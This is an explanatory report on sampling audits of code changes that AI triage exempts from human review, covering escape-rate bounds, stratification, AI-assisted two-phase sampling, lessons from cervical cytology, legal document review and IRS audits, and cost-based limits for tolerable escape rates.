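Wendell and Schmee's method usually has to search all the possible splits of escapes among the strata, which becomes impractical beyond about three strata. The search is much simpler when none of the samples contains an escape. The calculation then needs only the chance that every sample is clean, and the worst case for this team is that all the escapes are in documentation and tests. Fisher's combination is fast with any number of strata and can give a tighter bound when the strata differ a lot.

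Every stratum, even one that everyone believes is safe, needs a minimum number of audits. If the team audited no documentation or tests, it couldn't rule out any escape rate there. Liu and colleagues set a minimum of two judgements per stratum, which is enough to calculate a variance, but two clean audits leave an upper bound of 78% on the escape rate. Lowering that bound to 5% takes about 59 clean audits. For an overall bound of 1%, documentation and tests would need about 150 clean audits, which is their proportional share. Proportional allocation therefore suits a team that mainly wants an upper bound, while Neyman allocation suits one that mainly wants an estimate.

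A separate guarantee for each stratum takes many more audits than one for the whole quarter. To bound the escape rate at 1% in each of the three strata, the team would need 270 clean audits of documentation and tests, 264 of interface changes and refactors, and 189 of changes near the cut-off. The total is 723, compared with 283 for the quarter as a whole. The team can reduce the total by tolerating a higher escape rate in strata where escapes do less harm.

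### Giving each change its own chance of selection

A team can set a separate chance of selection for each change, based on its risk score, instead of using strata. It can then estimate the total number of escapes with the *Horvitz–Thompson* method, which divides each escape found by that change's chance of selection. In the stratified example, changes near the cut-off had a chance of 92 in 299, so each escape there counts as 3.25 escapes. Interface changes and refactors had a chance of 133 in 1,196, so each escape there counts as nine. Four escapes near the cut-off and one among the interface changes and refactors represent about 22 escapes, the same total as before.

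The ideal audit chances follow the same logic as Neyman allocation. According to *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), they should be proportional to the square root of each item's contribution to the variance. When escapes are rare, a change four times as likely to be an escape should be about twice as likely to be audited.

Giving some changes a very small chance of selection is risky. If a change with a 1% chance is selected and turns out to be an escape, it counts as 100 escapes and adds 3.3 percentage points to the quarter's estimate. If the lottery misses all such escapes, the estimate will be too low and will probably look more precise than it is.

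Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, ran into this problem with credit card fraud. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. The researchers tested three methods that select items partly by how uncertain a model is about them. With 2.5% of the transactions examined, the methods' 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 63% to 82% of the time, compared with 92% for uniform sampling. The model had given 39 of the fraudulent transactions a fraud probability below 1%, so they were less likely to be selected. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples without them underestimated both the fraud rate and its uncertainty. The intervals fell short even though each method spread half of its selection probability evenly over all the transactions.

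Escapes could be just as rare, and the worst ones may be changes that triage confidently labelled LOW. It is therefore safer to divide the changes into a few strata and audit a reasonable minimum number from each than to finely tune every change's chance of selection. The team should also record each change's chance of selection when it draws the sample, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

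Changes picked for targeted checks, such as those that drew complaints, have no known chance of selection, so Horvitz–Thompson weights can't correct for how they were picked. Medical researchers face a similar problem, called *verification bias*, when only some patients get a definitive test. *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies* (Alonzo and Pepe, 2003) compares ways to avoid it. These methods need information about how patients came to be tested, which a list of complaints doesn't provide.

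A team can still count targeted checks if it puts the targeted changes in their own stratum and reads all of them. Suppose engineers read all 20 changes that drew complaints and find six escapes, which count as six without scaling. If they also audit a random 300 of the other 2,970 changes and find two more escapes, those two represent about 20. The estimated total would be about 26, or 0.9% of the 2,990 skipped changes.

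### One mistake repeated in many changes

Coding agents often make similar changes in batches, so one mistake can recur throughout a batch. The quarter's upper bound remains valid if the lottery picks changes individually, but not if the team audits whole batches and treats the changes as independent. Teams may still want to audit whole batches because an auditor who has understood one change can read the rest of the batch quickly.

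The *design effect* measures how much precision the team loses. For batches of equal size, it is

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of audited changes from each batch and r is the correlation between changes in the same batch. If r is 0, one escape in a batch tells the auditor nothing about the others. If r is 0.5 and escapes are rare, about half of the other changes in that batch will also be escapes. If r is 1, the changes in a batch are either all escapes or all clean.

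Suppose the team audits 30 batches of 10 changes and r is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 300 audits give about as much information as 55 independent ones. If they are all clean, the upper bound is about 5%, compared with 1% for 300 independent audits.

Ashley and colleagues quote an extreme case from the statisticians Korn and Graubard. Every item is an error in 10% of the batches, and the other 90% have no errors. An auditor picks 10 batches of 100 and reads all 1,000 items. The auditor will see no errors 35% of the time, and a formula that treats the items as independent will then put the upper bound on the error rate at 0.3%, although the true rate is 10%. With a design effect of 100, the 1,000 items count as 10 independent ones, and the bound is 26%.

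Repeated mistakes weaken a forecast for next quarter even when the lottery picks individual changes, and the design effect also measures by how much. If every skipped change came from a batch of 20, each change picked by a one-in-ten lottery would be joined by an average of 1.9 others from its batch. With r at 0.5, the design effect is 1.95. A clean sample of 299 would then support a forecast of about 2% for similar work next quarter, although the bound for this quarter would still be 1%.

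Mistakes may repeat across related models as well as within a batch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models with the same base architecture make more of the same errors, so agents with different names can share a weakness. A team should record the batch and the underlying model for each escape. When auditors find one, engineers should run a targeted check on the rest of its batch.

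### Having an AI read every skipped change

The team could have a second AI model read all 2,990 skipped changes and have people audit only a sample. Statisticians call this *two-phase sampling*. *The Cost-Effectiveness of Reclassification Sampling for Prevalence Estimation* (Bekmetjev, VanBruggen and colleagues, 2012) defines it as using an imperfect classifier on everything and a gold standard on a subset. Here the human audit is the gold standard, although auditors miss some escapes too.

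*Prediction-powered inference* is a recent way to combine the two sets of results. It starts with the share of changes that the AI flags and uses the human audits to correct it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives a version with an adjustable weight, λ:

escape rate = λ × (share of unaudited changes flagged) + average over audited changes of (verdict − λ × flag)

The verdict is 1 for an escape and 0 otherwise, and the flag is 1 if the AI objected and 0 otherwise. Suppose the AI flags 2.4% of the unaudited changes and seven of the 300 audited ones, and auditors find two escapes. With λ set to 1, the estimate is 2.4% + (2 − 7)/300, or 0.7%. With λ set to 0, the AI's flags have no effect, and the estimate is the ordinary 2 in 300. For any value of λ chosen in advance, the estimate is correct on average, even if the AI's flags are poor.

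The benefit depends heavily on false alarms. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for the variance. The table applies them to a simple random sample of 300 with an escape rate of 0.65%, on a scale where the ordinary estimate is 100. The last row uses the error rates that Shen and colleagues measured for Claude Opus 5.5 on Django patches.

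| Share of escapes flagged | Share of sound changes flagged | Total flags | Variance with λ = 1 | Variance with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 15 | 64 | 57 |
| 60% | 2% | 71 | 383 | 92 |
| 55% | 5.7% | 180 | 978 | 98 |

An AI reader that almost never raises a false alarm would cut the variance by more than 40%. One that flags 2% of sound changes cuts it by at most 8%, because about 59 of its 71 flags are false alarms. With λ set to 1, those false alarms nearly quadruple the variance. Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, the best λ already gets as much precision as possible from the flags, so a cleverer formula would not make up for the false alarms.

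The team also has to estimate the best λ, and two escapes are very little data for that. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows, for a simplified case, that an estimated λ helps only if the correlation between the AI's output and the human labels exceeds a certain level. If the correlation is zero, estimating λ makes the result worse. Before paying for the AI readings, a team can use the sample-size formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) to estimate how many audits the readings would save.

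Using the flags to choose which changes people read works much better than using them only to correct a random sample. Suppose the AI flags 71 changes, as in the middle row. Auditors read all 71 and use the other 229 audits on a random sample of the unflagged changes. The flagged stratum contains about 12 of the quarter's 19 escapes, and its count has no sampling error. The variance of the overall estimate falls by nearly half, compared with 8% when the flags only correct a random sample. If the flags were worthless, the variance would rise by about a quarter.

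Once the strata capture the information in the AI's scores, using the same scores to correct the estimate improves it little. When Liu and colleagues sorted items into ten score groups, even the best possible linear correction in each group reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%.

Either method needs current random audits. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections depend on how representative the human-labelled examples are, and that they are often least stable when the AI judge is weak. Old incidents or planted defects can't replace the random sample, because they may be easier or harder for the AI to detect than this quarter's escapes. The unflagged stratum needs a large sample because it contains all of the AI's misses.

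*Two-Phase Sampling for Simultaneous Prevalence Estimation and Case Detection* (2004) argues that two-phase designs are not always worthwhile for precision alone, but can be justified in medicine if they find more patients who need treatment. The same argument applies to code. A simple random sample of 300 changes would find about two of the quarter's escapes, while reading the 71 flagged changes and 229 others would find about 12, which engineers could then repair.

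## What have other fields learned from re-checking a sample of cleared cases?

Medical laboratories have argued for decades about whether re-checking cleared cases should find as many mistakes as possible or measure how common mistakes are. Lawyers and tax authorities also re-check cleared cases, and all three fields have done so long enough to learn how these checks go wrong.

### A tenth of the negative smears

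In a cervical smear, or Pap test, a specialist called a cytotechnologist checks a slide of cells for early signs of cancer. If the cytotechnologist reads the slide as negative, usually nobody looks at it again, so a mistake can stay hidden for years. US regulations therefore require a second qualified person to rescreen at least 10% of the negative smears before the laboratory reports the results. The laboratory must choose these smears at random but also include some from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Cytotechnologists should not be able to tell in advance which slides will be rescreened.

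Mixing random and high-risk smears in a rescreen makes the results harder to interpret. According to the US CDC report *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*, only a random rescreen can give a laboratory's *false-negative rate*, the share of all abnormal smears that the laboratory missed. A focused review helps locate weak staff or practices.

In the report's example, a laboratory screens 1,000 smears and finds 20 abnormal ones. Rescreening the other 980 turns up five more, so the laboratory missed five of 25, a false-negative rate of 20%. The CDC thinks a rate above 20% may call for an investigation. However, a random tenth of the 980 would include none of the five about 59% of the time.

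Identifying one weak cytotechnologist is harder still, because each person reads only some of the slides and rescreeners also miss abnormalities. Suppose two cytotechnologists each read 30 abnormal smears, and one misses two while the other misses nine. Even if rescreening were perfect, a 10% sample would find no mistakes by the weaker one 39% of the time. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, cite a trial in which rescreeners recognised only 30% of missed abnormalities when even the mildest were counted. At that sensitivity, the sample would find no mistakes by the weaker cytotechnologist 76% of the time and none by the better one 94% of the time, so a clean record would hardly distinguish them.

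Poor rescreening makes the original screening look better. *Automated Cytology Workload* (Gill, 2012), a consultant's comment to a federal advisory committee, cites a laboratory that rescreened 200,000 smears in three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 cytotechnologists. Gill doubts that such results reflect good screening. If cytotechnologists find 90% of abnormal smears and rescreeners find half of the rest, the laboratory will report a false-negative rate of about 5%. It will report nearly the same rate if the cytotechnologists find only 70% and the rescreeners find an eighth of the rest. According to Renshaw and colleagues, most US laboratories claim, based on rescreening, to find well over 95% of abnormal smears, but large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%.

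Renshaw and colleagues' own laboratory, at McGill University in Montreal, reversed the order. A colleague looked at each of 51,792 smears for 45 to 90 seconds before the full screening, and the full screener didn't know the result. No abnormal smears had been removed yet, so the laboratory could count how many the quick look caught and correct for the ones it missed. It estimated its sensitivity at 85% in one period and 88% in the next. Individual results ranged from 64% to 100%, but some of that range is probably due to chance, since one person's figure came from only 281 smears, which would contain about nine abnormal ones.

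### Finding mistakes or measuring them

Many laboratories outside the US prefer a quick second look at every negative Pap smear to a full rescreen of a tenth of them. Wales made the quick review standard in its national programme, as *Technological advances* describes. Arbyn and Schenck pooled 14 studies of the quick method in *Detection of false negative Pap smears by rapid reviewing*. They found that it caught 4.7 times as many missed abnormalities as fully rescreening a tenth of the smears, and 7.9 times as many of the high-grade ones that are most likely to become cancer.

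A targeted review can also find more than a random one. In a Brazilian thesis, Tavares reports that a quick look before the full screening found 132 additional abnormal smears, a review of smears from high-risk patients found 32, and a review of a random 10% found seven.

At 60 seconds a slide, a quick look at every negative smear takes about one and a half times as long as fully rescreening a tenth of them at six or seven minutes each. But *Performance of 3 Methods for Quality Control for Gynecologic Cytology Diagnoses* (Utagawa, Shirata and colleagues, 2008) reports that the quick look took between 1.75 and 4.25 minutes per conventional smear, including the time to record the result and change the slide. On those timings, the quick look's advantage per hour shrinks and may disappear, unless the six or seven minutes for a full rescreen also leave out recording and changing slides.

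These comparisons also count only the mistakes each method found. A random 10% sample cannot be expected to find most mistakes, but it is much better for estimating how many there are. Utagawa and colleagues' 10% rescreen appears to have been useful in this way, although they dismissed it as offering no significant results. They fully rescreened 370 of the 3,067 negative smears and found abnormal cells in 22. At that rate, all 3,067 would include about 180 abnormal smears. The quick rescreen of all 3,067 found 77, so it probably missed more than half, which the laboratory could not have known without the full rescreen.

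McCrory, Matchar and Bastian (1999) reached a similar view in *Evaluation of Cervical Cytology*, a review for the US government. They noted the criticism that the 10% rule is costly and does little to improve sensitivity, but thought the rule might still be important for assessing quality.

The cytology evidence is a reason not to use a random audit of code changes to rank individual coding agents or teams, because the audit would find too few escapes from each to compare them. It also suggests that when a random audit finds nothing, a team should check its auditors' accuracy before concluding that its triage model works well.

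### The documents that software discards

In a US lawsuit, each side must search its files and hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. The files may include millions of emails, so lawyers often use software to predict which documents are relevant, and never read the ones it ranks lowest. This *technology-assisted review* closely resembles code triage, and opposing lawyers have good reason to distrust it.

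The discarded documents form the *null set*. *Elusion* is the share of the null set that is relevant, and an *elusion test* estimates it from a random sample. The opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* takes these definitions from a standard glossary. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set. The defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. That offer has the same weakness as waiting for customers to complain about bugs, since the plaintiffs may not know what they haven't seen.

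Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is the counterpart of the escape rate. *Recall* is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, and it can be poor even when elusion is very low. Suppose a review finds 5,000 relevant documents and discards a million. A random sample of 2,000 discarded documents contains 10 relevant ones, so elusion is 0.5%. But 0.5% of a million is 5,000, so the review missed as many relevant documents as it found, and its recall is 50%. If it had discarded only 100,000 documents, the same elusion would mean 500 missed documents and a recall of 91%.

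Medical researchers have confused the false-negative rate, which is the share of real cases a test misses, with the share of negative results that are wrong. CDC's *Appendix A. False Negatives and False Negative Rates (FNRs)* lists published false-negative rates from under 1% to 93%, and explains that some studies had reported the second measure instead. In one study of 19,474 smears, 2.0% of the negative smears were wrong, but the false-negative rate was 30%. Lawyers would describe these results as 2% elusion and 70% recall.

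The same confusion could make a triage model look better than it is. Suppose the invented team's escape rate is 0.5%, half of what it tolerates, which means 15 escapes a quarter. Suppose also that the 2,210 changes triage sent to human reviewers contained another 15 defects of the same kind. Triage would then have sent reviewers half of the defects, while picking 2,210 changes at random would have sent them 43%. The low escape rate would be accurate, but it would mostly reflect how rare defects are in this team's code, and a new agent that made more mistakes could raise it quickly.

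### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The best-known attempt to measure recall in a lawsuit comes from a price-fixing case against chicken producers. The order in U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) divides the documents into three piles when a party uses technology-assisted review. The party must draw a random sample of 500 documents that the review found relevant, 500 that human reviewers rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded from human review. (If people reviewed everything, the samples are 500 relevant documents and 2,500 rejected ones.)

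The party then mixes the 3,000 documents together and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer judges each one without knowing which pile it came from or how anyone had labelled it before. Scaling each sample up to the size of its pile gives an estimate of recall. In this example, the sample sizes come from the order and the other figures are invented:

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
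|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found relevant | 50,000 | 500 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Rejected by people | 100,000 | 500 | 25 | 5,000 |
| Excluded by software | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 10,000 |

The review found 45,000 of an estimated 60,000 relevant documents, a recall of 75%. Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the number isn't decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are important or merely repeat what the review had already found. If too many important ones remain, the party continues the search and repeats the test.

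Even a sample of 2,000 documents gives an imprecise estimate of how many relevant ones were missed in a pile of a million, because each relevant document in the sample represents 500 in the pile. If the sample contains 20, the 95% interval runs from about 6,100 to 15,400 missed documents. That uncertainty alone would put recall anywhere from 69% to 80%, so the example can't show whether recall is at the top of the court's range or just below the bottom. Tradennick and Pickens, writing about document review, note that adequate recall is especially hard to prove when few of the documents are relevant. Escapes are probably rarer than relevant emails, and few software teams will audit 2,000 changes.

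The protocol also depends on a complete collection. It tests only documents that remain after keyword searches and other filters. Those filters could remove an important email that used an unexpected word, and the recall estimate wouldn't count it as missed. A code audit has the same gap if its list omits changes that bypassed triage.

Software teams could copy the blind mixing. The invented team could add ten human-reviewed changes a week to its 23 audits, each in its pre-review form and without the reviewer's comments. Auditors could then no longer assume that triage had marked every change low-risk. The team could also measure how often auditors found the defects that reviewers had caught, and over several quarters it could estimate triage's recall. The ten extra audits would take about five hours a week. Defects in high-risk changes may be easier or harder to spot than escapes, though,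 so the auditors' success with them is only a rough guide to how well they detect escapes.

### Tax returns chosen by lottery

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns for risk and audits many of the highest-scoring ones. Its National Research Program separately audits a random sample. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the sample takes account of characteristics such as self-employment, and the IRS uses the results to estimate part of the *tax gap*, the difference between what people owe and what they pay on time. For 2014 to 2016, the gap was $496 billion a year, or 15% of the tax owed.

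Audits of high-scoring returns can't give that estimate, just as complaints about code changes can't give an escape rate. If taxpayers discover a new way to hide income that the score doesn't account for, these audits will keep finding the old kinds of error, and the score will seem to work as well as before. Random audits include some low-scoring returns, so they can reveal the new method and provide data for a better score.

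GAO's *Tax Administration* (2002) reports that the IRS, without recent random audits, worried it was getting worse at choosing returns to audit, which could mean more unnecessary audits of people who had paid correctly. The agency had last measured compliance using returns for 1988, and it planned a new random sample of 49,000 returns. A follow-up report, also called *Tax Administration*, says about 47,000 returns were under review, all for 2001.

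Triage models have the same problem. If a team retrains its model only on changes that people reviewed, the training data contains no examples of changes the model wrongly labeled LOW. A random audit adds a few each quarter. The team then needs a new random sample to judge the retrained model, because a model should do well on examples it was trained on.

IRS examiners also miss some errors, so the agency uses a statistical method to account for them. GAO reports that this adjustment nearly doubles the estimate it is applied to. Dividing a code audit's result by the auditors' sensitivity serves the same purpose.

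Much of the burden of random tax audits falls on the taxpayers, many of whom have done nothing wrong. The IRS had hoped to handle more of the first cases in its new random audit program without interviews. But Laffie, in *National Research Program*, reports that examiners chose nearly 90% of 46,007 cases for face-to-face audits and accepted only 5.5% of the returns as accurate without going further. An earlier program had ended amid cost overruns and complaints about intrusiveness. The agency also gives up the money its examiners could have recovered from more suspicious returns. A code audit burdens authors much less, because an auditor can usually read a change without involving its author. It mainly takes up the auditor's time, which the team could otherwise spend on changes that look more likely to contain defects.

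Random selection can also fail without anyone noticing. In 2022, the press reported that the IRS had picked two former senior FBI officials, both frequent targets of President Trump's criticism, for these supposedly random audits. *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), examined whether the selection had been random. According to a law firm's summary, Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed but Not Politically Motivated* (2022), the inspectors found no misconduct, but they did find that the way the IRS cut its original sample down to smaller ones had left an opportunity for tampering. They also found a programming error, apparently dating from 2010, that had affected the selection.

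A code audit depends on a similar script, probably one that few people read. The team should save each week's list of skipped changes, the script and the random seed. Someone outside the team should occasionally rerun the selection to check that it picks the same 23 changes.

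## What escape rate is too high?

The invented team tightens triage when its escape rate is above 1%, a number it chose arbitrarily. A workable limit has to allow some escapes, though some companies choose the simpler target of zero. North wants Rewind to reach ninety days after full rollout with no incidents or reverts that trace back to a bot-approved change. Rewind merges over a thousand pull requests a month, so its bot might approve about 1,200 in those ninety days. If the bot's approvals were reverted at the 0.2% rate of Vercel's low-risk changes, the chance of having no reverts would be only about 9%. Human reviewers would usually miss the same target. One way to choose a limit is to compare the harm escapes cause with the work needed to prevent them.

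### The break-even rate

The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed a rule of this kind for factories that buy parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains it using the cost of inspecting one part, k1, and the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a defective part, k2. Inspecting nothing is cheapest if the fraction of defective parts is below k1/k2, and inspecting every part is cheapest if the fraction is above it.

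In one of Deming's examples, a television maker spent $0.30 testing each circuit, and a defective circuit cost $30 to repair later. The break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were defective. By testing them all, the company wasted almost $0.30 per circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate of 0.05%, so checking them all was cheaper.

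Deming assumed that inspection finds every defective part and that a final test stops every faulty product before it leaves. Code reviewers miss some escapes, and customers may be the first to find them. So the rule needs a third input, s, the share of escapes that a review stops, and k2 has to include harm to customers. If p is the escape rate, the expected cost per change is

without review: p × k2

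with review: k1 + (1 − s) × p × k2

Here k2 is the extra cost of an escape compared with fixing the same defect during review. Review is cheaper when k1 is less than s × p × k2, which means when

p > k1 / (s × k2)

If a review costs $50, an escape costs $10,000 and review stops half of escapes, the break-even rate is $50/$5,000, or 1%. For the invented team, reviewing the 2,990 changes that skipped review in one quarter would cost about $150,000. At an escape rate of 1%, the 30 escapes would cost about $300,000, and review would prevent about $150,000 of that.

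### How much the inputs matter

| Change to the example | Break-even rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| A review costs $25 | 0.5% |
| A review costs $100 | 2% |
| An escape costs $2,000 | 5% |
| An escape costs $50,000 | 0.2% |
| Review stops 80% of escapes | 0.63% |
| Review stops 20% of escapes | 2.5% |

Errors in the three inputs multiply. The break-even rate is 0.06% with the table values that lower it and 25% with the values that raise it.

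The cost of a review is the easiest input to estimate, but it's still disputed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) puts reviewing at 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations. It argues that human review already costs more than it is worth because AI reviewers leave so few defects for people to find. In the formula, p has then fallen below the break-even rate. That may be true at some companies, but each would have to measure its escape rate to know.

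A review can also be useful when it finds no defect. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) lists knowledge transfer, shared ownership, design feedback and informal mentoring as benefits. If a team values these at $10 a review, the net cost is $40 and the break-even rate falls to 0.8%. Adams and colleagues think the loss of shared knowledge is acceptable at Meta for now but may not remain so as automation covers more of the code.

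On the other hand, reviewing easy changes has the further drawback of leaving less time for hard ones. Phamous and colleagues report that after Vercel stopped requiring review of low-risk changes, the share of HIGH-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Rubber-stamping of HIGH-risk changes hardly fell, though, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

The value of s has to describe the review a change would actually get. The careful half-hour review in the example costs $50 and stops half of escapes. A five-minute glance costs about $8, a sixth as much, but if it stops only 5% of escapes, its break-even rate is 1.7%, which makes it worse value than the careful review.

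The cost of an escape is the hardest input to estimate. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017) accepts the logic of Deming's formula but objects that this cost is mostly damage to a company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. If the invented team knows only that an escape costs between $2,000 and $50,000, it could defend any tolerable rate from 0.2% to 5%.

### Why the rule needs a stable, known rate

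Deming's rule never recommends reviewing only some of the changes. If a team reviews a fraction f of them, the expected cost per change is

p × k2 + f × (k1 − s × p × k2)

This rises or falls in a straight line as f increases, so the cheapest choice is always to review none or all.

The rule requires knowing p, and the team knows p only through random audits. By the rule alone, those audits lose money. At an escape rate of 0.2%, a $50 audit prevents at most $10 of harm on average, so 299 audits lose about $12,000 a quarter. But if the rate rose to 3% and nobody noticed, skipping review would cost about $300,000 a quarter more than reviewing everything. SPC for Excel similarly warns that a factory that stops inspecting must still check enough parts to know that the supplier's defect rate is stable.

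A triage policy can itself change the escape rate. Wang reports that engineers at Assembled began shaping their pull requests to fit the approval policy. Many of the effects were helpful, such as better testing evidence and smaller changes. But Wang warns that if a policy is too loose, people will send work through it to avoid close review. An escape rate measured under one policy may therefore not hold under the next.

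The expected cost depends on the best estimate of the escape rate, not on the upper bound. If 299 audits find one escape, the best estimate is 0.33% and the upper bound is 1.58%. Reviewing everything would waste about $100,000 a quarter if the true rate is 0.33%, while skipping review would waste about $87,000 a quarter if it is 1.58%. On cost alone, the team should probably keep skipping review, because the lower rate fits the sample better. Requiring the upper bound to be below the break-even rate is more cautious, and the best reason to do so is that an escape may cost far more than the team thinks.

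### When a few escapes do most of the harm

An average cost of $10,000 per escape could come from 100 escapes that cost $10,000 each, or from 99 that cost $1,000 each and one that costs $901,000. If review stops half of each kind, the break-even rate is 1% in both cases. But in the second case, a team that estimates the average from 12 past escapes has an 89% chance of having none of the expensive kind in its sample. It would then estimate the average at $1,000 and the break-even rate at 10%.

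The long-run average may also be the wrong thing to minimise. With 30 escapes a quarter, about three-quarters of quarters would include no expensive one. Damage in each of those quarters would be only $30,000, so skipping review would seem to save money. A quarter with one expensive escape would cost $930,000. A large company can absorb that, but a small one might not survive it. The savings on reviews also don't help customers whose data has leaked.

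AI reviewers find severe defects more often than mild ones, and human reviewers may too. If review stopped 80% of the expensive escapes and half of the others, it would prevent about $7,700 of harm per escape instead of $5,000, and the break-even rate would fall to 0.65%.

If the team grades each escape as severe or ordinary, it can set a separate limit for each grade. At these costs, and if review stops half of each kind, the break-even rate is 10% for ordinary escapes and 0.011% for severe ones. Auditors can easily check the limit for ordinary escapes, but checking the limit for severe ones would take about 27,000 clean audits, or more than 22 years at 299 a quarter.

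### Code that always needs a human

If an escape costs $901,000 and a $50 review stops half of them, the review pays for itself when one change in 9,000 is such an escape. An audit can't enforce a limit that low, so a team has to keep changes that could cause a severe loss out of the low-risk category, even if none has ever gone wrong.

The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. North gives the example of a twelve-line migration that adds an index to a table of fifty million rows. It can lock the table and take down the live service, while a 3,000-line change that regenerates standard code may carry almost no risk. Rewind's bot can never approve changes to authentication, authorisation, secrets, encryption or the rules on who may approve future changes. The company used an AI to propose a list of protected paths for each repository, then had people correct it. In its risk assessment,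 Rewind also rated 13 ways the system could fail by likelihood and worst credible impact, which avoids relying on an average.

Other companies exclude similar code. Assembled's policy excludes code for authentication, billing and permissions. Adams and colleagues report that Meta's RADAR excludes code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. RADAR also permanently blocks some automated sources of changes because they have caused incidents or target sensitive areas.

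Wang warns that when a policy excludes too many changes, engineers try it twice, get rejected and stop asking. The team then saves no review time and gets no evidence about which restrictions it could drop.

### Separate limits for each stratum

For the remaining code, the break-even rule works better when applied to each stratum separately. The table uses the invented strata and escape rates from the stratified audit, adds an invented cost per escape for each stratum, and keeps the assumption that a review costs $50 and stops half of escapes.

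| Stratum | Escape rate | Cost per escape | Break-even rate | Cost of reviewing all | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and tests | 0.1% | $1,000 | 10% | $74,750 | $750 |
| Interface changes and refactors | 0.5% | $5,000 | 2% | $59,800 | $14,950 |
| Near the cut-off | 4% | $20,000 | 0.5% | $14,950 | $119,600 |
| All | 0.65% | $13,900 | 0.72% | $149,500 | $135,300 |

With a single limit of 0.72%, the team would keep skipping review for all exempted changes, because their overall escape rate is 0.65%. But reviewing only the changes near the cut-off would save about $105,000 a quarter. The escape rate for those changes is eight times their break-even rate, so reviewing them would still save money even if the estimated cost of an escape were several times too high.

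Limits can also differ because teams accept different amounts of risk. Each organisation within Meta sets its own limits on the risk score. Adams and colleagues report that one organisation effectively ignores the score for bot-written changes and relies on the AI reviewer.

### Doing no worse than reviewed changes

An alternative standard accepts changes that skip review if they do no worse than reviewed ones. This avoids having to guess how much harm an escape does. Vercel's *evaluating ai coding agents* similarly recommends that teams choosing a coding agent compare it with their own baselines "rather than an absolute bar".

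Supporters argue that human review is a low standard to meet. Intercom points out that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage. This shows that reviewers miss serious defects, but if every change needed human approval at the time, any product change that caused an outage would have been approved. The argument also leaves out the outages that reviewers prevented, which are much harder to count.

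Phamous and colleagues go further and call Vercel's mandatory review "theater", because 52% of reviews "produced nothing". But if the escape rate were 1%, a perfect reviewer who commented only on escapes would approve the other 99% of changes without comment. Approvals without comment would be evidence of poor review only if many of those changes had defects that a reviewer should have stopped.

Review may also prevent defects before the reviewer opens the change, because authors take more care when a colleague will read their work. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), software engineers described accountability in peer review as something like a social contract. When a language model did the reviewing, they still felt responsible to their own standards, but not to their colleagues. The study relies on engineers' own accounts, so it can't measure how many defects this prevents. Vercel's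 comparison can't measure it either, because an author whose change was classified as low-risk could still expect a colleague to look at it.

Some silent reviews were surely worthless. Vercel could have found out how many by planting defects in low-risk changes before it dropped the review requirement, then counting the defects its reviewers stopped.

Even with perfect data, "no worse than reviewed" can be too strict or too lax. If review stops half of the defects that would otherwise escape, the same changes will have twice the escape rate without it, and will fail the standard even when the extra escapes cost less than the reviews. The standard becomes too lax if reviewed changes get worse. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. A team that compared skipped changes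 only with current reviewed ones could let the incident rates of both more than triple and still pass its own test.

Review lowers the escape rate by s × p, and under the break-even rule it is worthwhile when that reduction is more than k1/k2, which is 0.5 percentage points in the example. As a compromise, the team could require the escape rate of skipped changes to be no more than 0.5 points higher than that of similar reviewed changes. It would still need to estimate the cost of an escape, but it could measure the effect of review directly instead of estimating s and p separately.

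### How many changes a fair comparison takes

A fair comparison would assign low-risk changes at random either to skip review or to have one, with no choice for the author. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a rate of 0.2% from one of 0.4% requires about 11,700 changes per group (7.84 × 0.00598 / 0.000004). Groups that large would produce about 23 and 47 bad outcomes. Vercel's whole trial had only 1,184 low-risk changes. If the invented team split its 230 low-risk changes a week evenly between the two groups, the experiment would take almost two years, and the coding agents, the triage model and the policy would probably all change in that time.

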